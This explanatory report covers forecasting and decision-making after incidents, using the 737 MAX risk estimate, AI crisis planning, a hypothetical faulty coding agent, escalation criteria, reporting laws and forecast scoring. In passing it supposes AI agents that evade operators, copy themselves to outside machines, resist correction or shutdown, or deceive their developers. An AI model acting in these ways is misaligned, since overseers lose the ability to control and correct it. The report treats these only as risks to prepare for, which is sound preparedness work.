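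### The forecast of further Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) produced a forecast of further harm that depended heavily on a parameter nobody had measured well. On 29 October, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with this kind of failure. The directive did not mention MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November.

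The FAA then used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many more crashes to expect. TARAM helps the agency decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and choose corrective action, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes the FAA's analysis, dated 3 December 2018, which assumed that one in 100 pilots would fail to react properly if MCAS activated wrongly. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said the FAA had assumed that 99 of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

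On that assumption, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years if nobody fixed MCAS, in a fleet it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. That is about one crash every two years, even after allowing for the emergency directive.

An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of them in the five months after the Lion Air crash, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

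The assumption about pilots had little support. In late 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to such a failure in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. The result was a reason to run more tests, since a single test can't establish how often crews would fail. If one crew in ten would fail, testing 20 crews would have an 88% chance of showing at least one failure.

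The House report doesn't reproduce the whole calculation, so readers can only test a different assumption by scaling the result, assuming that if twice as many crews fail, there will be twice as many crashes. The table does this and converts the estimate to the eight months before the expected fix. The conversion assumes that all 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years, which gives one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, and that 387 aircraft flew throughout the eight months.

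| Crews that fail to react properly | Expected crashes in 30 years | Chance of at least one crash in the eight months before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 74% |

The short-term figures are rough. If the FAA assumed the fleet would grow gradually to 4,800, its estimate implies a higher rate per aircraft, and all three percentages should be higher.

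The FAA had two decisions to make, and only one depended on the assumption. Murray and colleagues cite the agency's rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Even if all 4,800 aircraft had flown non-stop for 30 years, that limit would have allowed only about 1.3 crashes. The FAA's estimate under its optimistic assumption was about 12 times that, so the design clearly had to change, and the agency required it to. It was much less clear whether the aircraft could safely fly until the change was made, because the risk could have been 3% or well over 20%.

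A crash within the eight months was about nine times as likely if one crew in ten would fail as it was under the FAA's assumption. The second crash is therefore evidence against that assumption, but not proof, because a crash had a 3% chance even if the assumption was right. The Lion Air crash was also surprising on the FAA's figures, which imply at most a 4% chance of any such crash by then. It is weaker evidence, because the Lion Air crew did not have the directive.

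Crash counts could not have settled the question, because the number of crashes depends on the rate of wrongful MCAS activations multiplied by the share of crews who fail to recover. The FAA could not separate these two factors from crash counts, just as the duty team cannot separate a loss rate from a reporting fraction. Simulator tests, or records of flights on which crews had recovered, could have separated them.

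At a December 2019 hearing, Steve Dickson, by then head of the FAA, defended the decision. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient. Dickson told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made the estimate. In later written answers, he said it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. The House Transportation Committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen the estimate. The head of aviation safety said he was not familiar with its details.

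An independent review of the method, ordered by Congress, recommended better systematic risk modelling, according to Inquirer News' *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the method's output as "a very precise set of numbers" and criticises its use of subjective judgements in place of data. The FAA had to use some judgement in December 2018, when it had only one crash to go on. But adding a second column with a different assumption about pilots would have taken minutes, and would have shown the officials who did read the estimate how much it depended on a guess.

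### The case for planning without likelihoods

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) go further in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, arguing that governments should not base their plans for AI emergencies on how likely each emergency is. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. This requires predicting how AI will develop and fail, but experts' timelines for its development differ by orders of magnitude, new abilities can appear abruptly, and systems fail in unexpected ways.

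Even a good ranking may lead to poor preparation, because the most likely scenario rarely happens the way planners expected. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The UK's national security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. A new kind of AI failure could fall outside both limits.

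Some researchers propose asking what a government would need to be able to do across many emergencies. Their scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. For each type of emergency, they vary three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. For each scenario, they judge whether a capability would apply, whether a government could use it without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects. A government can then choose capabilities that help in many scenarios, or those that matter in the worst scenarios.

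In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so a government with only some of them might be unable to respond at all. These results are very tentative because the pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the full list, and each result was based on at most two ratings.

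The argument is persuasive for preparation that takes years, but it applies much less to a forecast for the next 24 hours. The difficulties that Mengesha and colleagues describe mostly concern which emergency will happen, and at 06:00 one has already happened. The coding agent's company knows which update is faulty, can count the copies that still have it, and will learn more within hours. An error in the forecast will also show up quickly, whereas a government may wait decades to find out whether its risk register was right.

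Mengesha and colleagues also say that their method doesn't determine when to act. A company might use it to decide that it needs a way of switching off every copy, but not to decide whether to switch them off this morning. Leaving out likelihoods doesn't make a plan neutral because, as they acknowledge, the choice of scenarios then determines how much weight each threat gets. In a US planning list they cite, 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting capabilities towards that threat. A duty team that refuses to estimate the risk and leaves the service running is likewise acting as if the risk were low.

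Their argument does apply to harm by a route that nobody listed. The 5% allowance for that in the company's configuration is little more than a guess, and an agent that evades its operators would make even the better-supported numbers doubtful. The company should prepare for such cases whatever the forecast is, for instance by making sure it can revoke every credential and by keeping logs that the agent can't alter. In December 2018 the FAA could also have looked for a measure that would work whether one crew in 100 would fail or one in two. Grounding the aircraft was such a measure, but it was expensive. To decide whether the risk justified grounding, the FAA would have needed a cost threshold and at least a rough probability.

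### When to give a range, or no number

The 30% forecast for the coding agent already averages over the possible loss rates. If the true rate were known, the forecast would probably move to somewhere between 11% (one loss per 102,000 deployment-hours) and 53% (one per 16,000). A team choosing between two actions can use the 30% as it stands, provided it trusts the starting value, the copy count and the model.

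A range is better when the forecast depends on something the team hasn't included in the average, especially if it will soon know the answer. At 06:00 the team might report that the risk is between 7% and 72%, depending on rollback coverage, and that the engineers will have a count by 07:00. Suppose the engineers then confirm 99% coverage, and a check of customers who have reported nothing suggests that at least half of the losses have been reported. The range narrows to 7–24%, and most of the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about how much weight to give the starting value.

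Forecasters who give a range should state what causes it. Readers who see only "between 30% and 66%" may assume that the truth is probably near the middle. If they see "30% if the fault is only in the agent, 66% if it has also spread through the library", they know to find out whether the fault has spread.

For some risks, the evidence supports only a rough band. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) to use likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. In the company's configuration, the estimated chance that somebody uses a leaked credential to destroy data was 2%. That estimate is the product of three inputs, each with a range. Multiplying the top ends of the ranges gives 27%, and multiplying the bottom ends gives 0.0005%. Neither extreme is likely, because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. Still, "probably a few per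 cent, possibly above 10%" describes the evidence better than "2%".

The team should not give a number when it can't put a limit on an important input and the forecast would only repeat its starting values. Suppose the agent may have copied itself to outside machines, and nobody knows how many copies there are, what they can reach or whether they are running. A precise probability would then give officials false confidence. The team can still report which copies it has stopped, which systems the agent could have reached, and what evidence would make a forecast possible. It should also say that the risk could be high, because people may take a missing number to mean there is nothing to worry about.

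## Acting on the forecast and checking it afterwards

Whether the coding agent's company should switch the service off depends on the 30% chance of another data loss, how much harm that loss would do, and how much a shutdown would cost. The cost-loss rule, familiar from weather decisions such as whether to grit the roads, is to act when the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of acting.

Suppose switching everything off for a day costs $400,000 and prevents all further losses, and each loss of data costs $2 million. At 95% rollback coverage, the constant-rate model expects 0.38 further losses in 24 hours, so the expected harm is

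0.38 × $2 million = about $760,000

and the company should shut down. At 99% coverage the expected harm is only about $150,000, so it should keep the service running. The two sides are equal when the model expects 0.2 losses, which takes about 260 faulty copies running all day. The choice therefore reverses at a coverage of about 97.4%.

At that point the chance of at least one loss is only 18%. A manager who waits to shut the service down until a loss is more likely than not would leave it on at 95% coverage, even though shutting it down would save $360,000 on average.

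### Cheaper responses than a full shutdown

The shutdown costs the 10,000 customers an average of $40 each. A customer who still has the faulty version faces an expected loss of about $1,500 over the day and should disconnect. If just those 500 customers disconnected, they would avoid the same $760,000 of harm for about $20,000. The company may not know who they are, but it can tell every customer how to check the version number.

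The approval step described earlier, which stops 85% of destructive commands, is another option. Suppose it costs $100,000 for the day and reaches the faulty copies. At 95% coverage it would leave about $115,000 of expected harm, for a total of $215,000. That is lower than the total for either the shutdown or the rollback alone, even though the shutdown passes the cost-loss test. The team should therefore add up the cost and remaining harm for every option.

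The rollback and the shutdown may both miss copies on customers' own machines. The shutdown is worth $400,000 only if it stops at least 52% of the copies that the rollback missed.

The company may also count only its own costs, but the rule gives the right answer for everyone only if the calculation includes everyone's losses. If the company's contracts limit compensation to $200,000 per loss, its expected bill at 95% coverage is $76,000, and it would save money by leaving the service on while customers bore the rest.

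### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

A company can end a shutdown after an hour, but nobody can restore data that had no backup. Suppose a full shutdown is the only option, coverage is equally likely to be 95% or 99%, and engineers will have a count by 07:00. If the team had to decide at 06:00 for the whole day, the average expected harm would be about $460,000, so it would shut down at a cost of $400,000. If it instead shuts down for one hour and then decides, the average total falls to about $280,000, because half the time it can safely turn the service back on. (This assumes that the cost of a shutdown is spread evenly over the day.)

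The average loss from leaving the service on for that hour would be almost the same, but nobody could undo the losses. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value". It is a reason to choose reversible precautions, but only while useful evidence is on its way.

When the potential harm is catastrophic, the arithmetic is still correct, but the answer depends entirely on a guess about a small probability. Suppose the agent may have reached a hospital network, where officials value the potential harm at $1 billion. The $400,000 shutdown is then worthwhile if it prevents a risk of more than 1 in 2,500. No duty team could tell on the first morning whether the risk was 1 in 1,000, which would justify the shutdown, or 1 in 10,000, which would not.

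One remedy is to agree on a limit beforehand. The forum essay *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that decision makers define in advance which risks they find acceptable and which emergency powers they will use if an incident exceeds those risks. The invented company could decide to disconnect any hospital if the estimated chance of a death is above 1 in 10,000, or if nobody can put an upper bound on that chance. The estimate has to include deaths from the disconnection, since a hospital may depend on the agent.

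### When to raise the alarm abroad

Another remedy is to make certain kinds of event trigger action whatever their estimated probability. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose this for the decision to involve other countries. Three conditions would trigger immediate escalation:

- an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
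- somebody has taken the weights of a model that could be seriously misused, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained
- the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down

There is a precedent in health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks.

For other incidents, assessors rate the harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic, and escalate if it is severe or above. They combine incidents that share a cause. The time window for this is 30 days when the incidents share a technical component and up to 90 days when different models behave similarly. If the harm is less than severe, assessors ask whether it is spreading across borders or has irreversible effects abroad. A near miss that could recur elsewhere leads to an alert instead of full escalation.

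For irreversible harm, the proposal starts from the worst case consistent with the first reports and lowers the estimate as evidence arrives. This makes sense for a warning, which causes little disruption. It would be a poor rule for shutdowns, because almost any incident has a terrible worst case at first, and the rule ignores the disruption a shutdown causes. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem: escalating on weak evidence may cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the process.

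The proposal tests its criteria on ten documented cases and on variations of each. The criteria led to escalation in five cases, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and the mass generation of sexualised images by Grok. They led to alerts in two, including an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, from which security researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. They led to no action in the other three, including a military targeting system, which is odd because the proposal says that it excludes no field. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria would miss a serious incident, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

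The most important finding for a forecaster is that rules requiring confirmed harm trigger late. A developer may discover that its model's weights have been stolen, but it can't see what the thief does with them, and the people who are later harmed may never learn about the theft. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) points out that by the time anyone connects the two, it may be too late to intervene. This conclusion comes from reading the rules and working through cases, so it doesn't show how long the delay would be. The reasoning is still sound, because waiting for confirmation means waiting until the probability of harm reaches 100%.

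The coding agent would probably not meet any of the three immediate conditions, and three lost databases might rate only as substantial harm. If the customers were in different countries and faulty copies were still running, the outcome would depend on whether containing the incident required international coordination. None of the eight criteria requires an estimate of the probability of further harm over a stated period, although one would help in judging whether that coordination was needed.

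### The legal deadlines

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both set deadlines for telling the authorities, and in both cases the longest is 15 days.

| Law | Event | Deadline | Does it apply in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Probably not in practice |
| | Death | 10 days | Probably not in practice |
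| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Probably not in practice |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Yes |
| | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Yes |

The European deadlines are upper limits. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider of a high-risk AI system must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

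Article 73 doesn't seem to bind anyone yet, though this has to be inferred. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponement doesn't name Article 73, which on paper has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the regulation was final, also listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules facing delay.

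Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office will also receive the Article 73 reports for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour report can go to any suitable authority, including the police (statutory text on CounselStack). The 24-hour duty depends on a forecast, because somebody has to judge whether there is an "imminent risk", but the law sets no probability threshold. The duty also applies only to a critical safety incident. In the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has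 already happened. The fourth, mentioned in the first section, covers models that deceive their developer.

Probably neither law would help the invented company's customers. A coding agent is not obviously a high-risk system under the EU Act, and nobody has been hurt. Property damage counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only above $1 billion, which would take more than 500 losses of $2 million each. Other laws, such as those on data protection, might still require a report. But the duty team can't rely on a legal deadline to ensure that it warns people in time, because even a 24-hour deadline could fall after the forecast window ends.

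### A forecast bulletin

A bulletin lets people outside the duty team act before any legal report is due. The first one for the invented case might look like this.

| Item | Forecast 1, issued at 06:20 |
|---|---|
| Question | Will any customer who had not lost data by 06:00 today lose data because of the faulty update by 06:00 tomorrow? |
| If the rollback continues | 36%, or about one in three |
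| If the company switches the service off instead | 7%, from leaked credentials and causes nobody has identified |
| Assumptions | The rollback has reached 95% of copies; customers have reported every loss so far; the previous version is safe |
| Main unknown | Rollback coverage: at 99% the first figure would be 15%, and at 80% it would be 74% |
| What customers can do | Check the version number, disconnect the agent if it is the faulty one, and report missing data |
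| Next update | 07:00, or sooner if the copy count changes |

The first figure is higher than 30% because it includes leaked credentials, damage from the rollback and the allowance for unlisted causes. The leaked credentials and unlisted causes would remain after a shutdown, so they hardly affect the choice between the two responses.

The bulletin gives customers a probability and something easy to do about it, because their decision is different from the company's. It doesn't say that the situation is under control, because customers could take that to mean they needn't check anything.

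### How reassurance misled people in L'Aquila

By March 2009, months of small earthquakes had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician was using radon measurements to predict a large one. On 31 March, government officials and scientists met there to assess the risk. In a television interview recorded just before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, said the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

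The reassurance was wrong even though a large earthquake was unlikely. Small earthquakes don't release enough energy to make a large one less likely, and a swarm of them usually raises the chance. Suppose the swarm had raised the daily chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). An official could reasonably have decided not to evacuate the city at that level, while a family in an old stone house could reasonably have decided to sleep in the car, since that would mean only one bad night. At the later trial, relatives described people who would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor but stayed in because of the reassurance.

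A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, though it shortened his sentence. In *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), the seismologist Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission on earthquake forecasting that Italy set up after the disaster, argues that the authorities let themselves be drawn into a yes-or-no question about whether a large earthquake was coming. They were trying to counter an unfounded prediction, and the simplest way was to say no.

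An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If a rumour spreads that the agent is about to wipe every customer's data, the company's press office will want to deny it. The denial would be accurate, but customers could take it to mean that their own data is safe. The press office could answer the rumour without that risk by saying, "We do not expect most customers to lose data, but there is about a one in three chance that at least one more will."

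### Scoring a forecast

After the window closes, the team can compare its forecast with what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% scores

(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if there is a further loss

(0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if there is none

Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of further harm is 30% and announces q expects to score 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest when q is 0.3.

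The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 30% forecast scores 1.20 if there is a further loss and 0.36 if there is none. Like the Brier score, this score rewards honesty, but it penalizes overconfidence about rare events much more heavily. If a catastrophe follows a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If it follows a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier score rises only to 1.00, but the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2. A forecast of zero would have an infinite logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is probably the better choice for severe harm, because a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk can justify very different precautions.

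The team should compare a model's score with a simple baseline. If a fifth of past incidents led to further harm, always forecasting 20% would give an average Brier score of 0.16. A model that can't score lower than that isn't worth maintaining. The team should also avoid counting a day of hourly updates as 24 separate tests, because nearly all the updates concern the same few events.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

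Seismologists can check their forecasts by counting aftershocks, because evacuating a town doesn't change how many occur. But if an AI company switches everything off after every alarming forecast, those forecasts will never be followed by harm, and most harm will follow reassuring ones. The company's forecasts will then look worthless even if every one was right.

The usual remedy is to forecast the outcome under each possible response, as the bulletin does, and score only the forecast for the response the company chose. This prevents the simplest error, but some bias remains because companies don't choose at random. Suppose the forecast for leaving the service on was 30% in each of 40 incidents, which was correct on average. Engineers shut down the 20 services that looked worst, where further harm would have followed in 45% of cases if they had stayed on. Engineers left the other 20 on,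 and further harm followed in 15% of cases. Anyone who scored only those 20 forecasts would conclude that they were twice as high as they should have been.

Another approach is to score predictions that the response can't affect. For example, nothing the team did at 06:30 could change whether usable credentials were outside the company at 06:00, and investigators may establish weeks later whether they were. The same is true of rollback coverage and the number of unreported losses at 06:00. These checks avoid the problem almost completely, but they test only the forecast's inputs, and a team with good inputs could still combine them badly.

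The company could also find out what would have happened by running the faulty version in an isolated copy of its service, with fake data and recorded customer tasks. A large company could afford to run 1,000 copies, which at the estimated loss rate would produce one loss about every 31 hours on average. The test would still not reproduce whatever was unusual about the customers who lost data.

Randomisation is the most reliable method in principle, but it has little use here. If a rollback takes six hours to reach everyone, the company can randomise the order without slowing the rollback, then compare losses among customers it reached early and late. But there would probably be only about one loss across the whole fleet in those six hours, so the company would have to combine data from many incidents. Leaving customers exposed for longer just to improve the statistics would be indefensible.

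A sensible approach is to record the forecast for each possible response before anyone decides, record the reasons for the decision, and later score the predictions about facts that were hidden at the time. Without the recorded reasons, nobody could tell which incidents the engineers had thought worst.

### Replays and exercises

A company with few incidents of its own can practise forecasting by replaying other organisations' incidents. In a replay, forecasters receive the evidence in the order responders received it, and forecast at several points before they learn what happened next. A replay of the attack on Hugging Face could pause for forecasts on 12, 16 and 19 July.

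Organisers can easily let later knowledge in by accident, so they have to sort the evidence by when it arrived, not by when the events it describes happened. They also can't test the company's starting values on incidents used to set them. A language model makes a poor participant if its training data includes news coverage of the attack, because its forecasts may reflect the actual outcome.

Organisers should replay every alert above a certain level in a given period, including the many that came to nothing. If they replay only famous disasters, someone who always says 90% will score very well. Public records contain few alerts that came to nothing, so the best replays will probably come from companies' private logs.

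Exercises test whether people can produce and use a forecast in time. In walkthroughs, for example, Gomez and colleagues found that an assessor under time pressure can't easily apply the EU Act's category of infringements of fundamental rights. They recommend agreeing on a measurable substitute beforehand. Organisers could give the duty team a wrong copy count, report one loss twice and ask for a bulletin within 15 minutes. They could also check whether the manager who receives the bulletin picks the response with the lowest total cost.

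An exercise can also partly test the probabilities if a computer generates the ending, rather than the organisers choosing it. The computer would draw a loss rate from the company's starting distribution, then generate losses and late reports at random. Over a few hundred simulated incidents, further losses should follow about 30% of the forecasts that gave them a 30% chance. If they don't, there is an error in the team's calculations. The starting values could be wrong even if the results match, because the simulation assumes those values are correct.

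### How many forecasts it takes

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The table shows roughly how many independent incidents are needed for an 80% chance of detecting various errors at the usual 5% significance level.

| Forecast | How often harm really follows | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 44 |
| 30% | 40% | 170 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 |
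| 1% | 2% | 980 |

A company with four serious incidents a year would need 11 years to discover that its 30% forecasts should have been 50%. It would have changed its agent many times by then, so the result would be weak evidence about its current forecasts. Large errors in small probabilities show up much sooner. If a team forecasts a 0.1% chance of further harm for each of ten incidents and harm follows two of them, its model is almost certainly wrong.

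If twenty such companies pooled their forecasts, they could find the first error in about seven months and the second in a little over two years. In practice it would take longer, because their forecasts wouldn't all be 30%. They would also need to use the same definitions of harm and the same forecast window. And they would have to submit every forecast before the outcome was known, because otherwise the companies with embarrassing forecasts would be the least likely to share them.

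Regulators could collect such records, but current rules don't require them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to report to the legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Those reports may eventually describe what followed each incident, but nobody will be able to score developers' forecasts against them without a record of those forecasts from the time.
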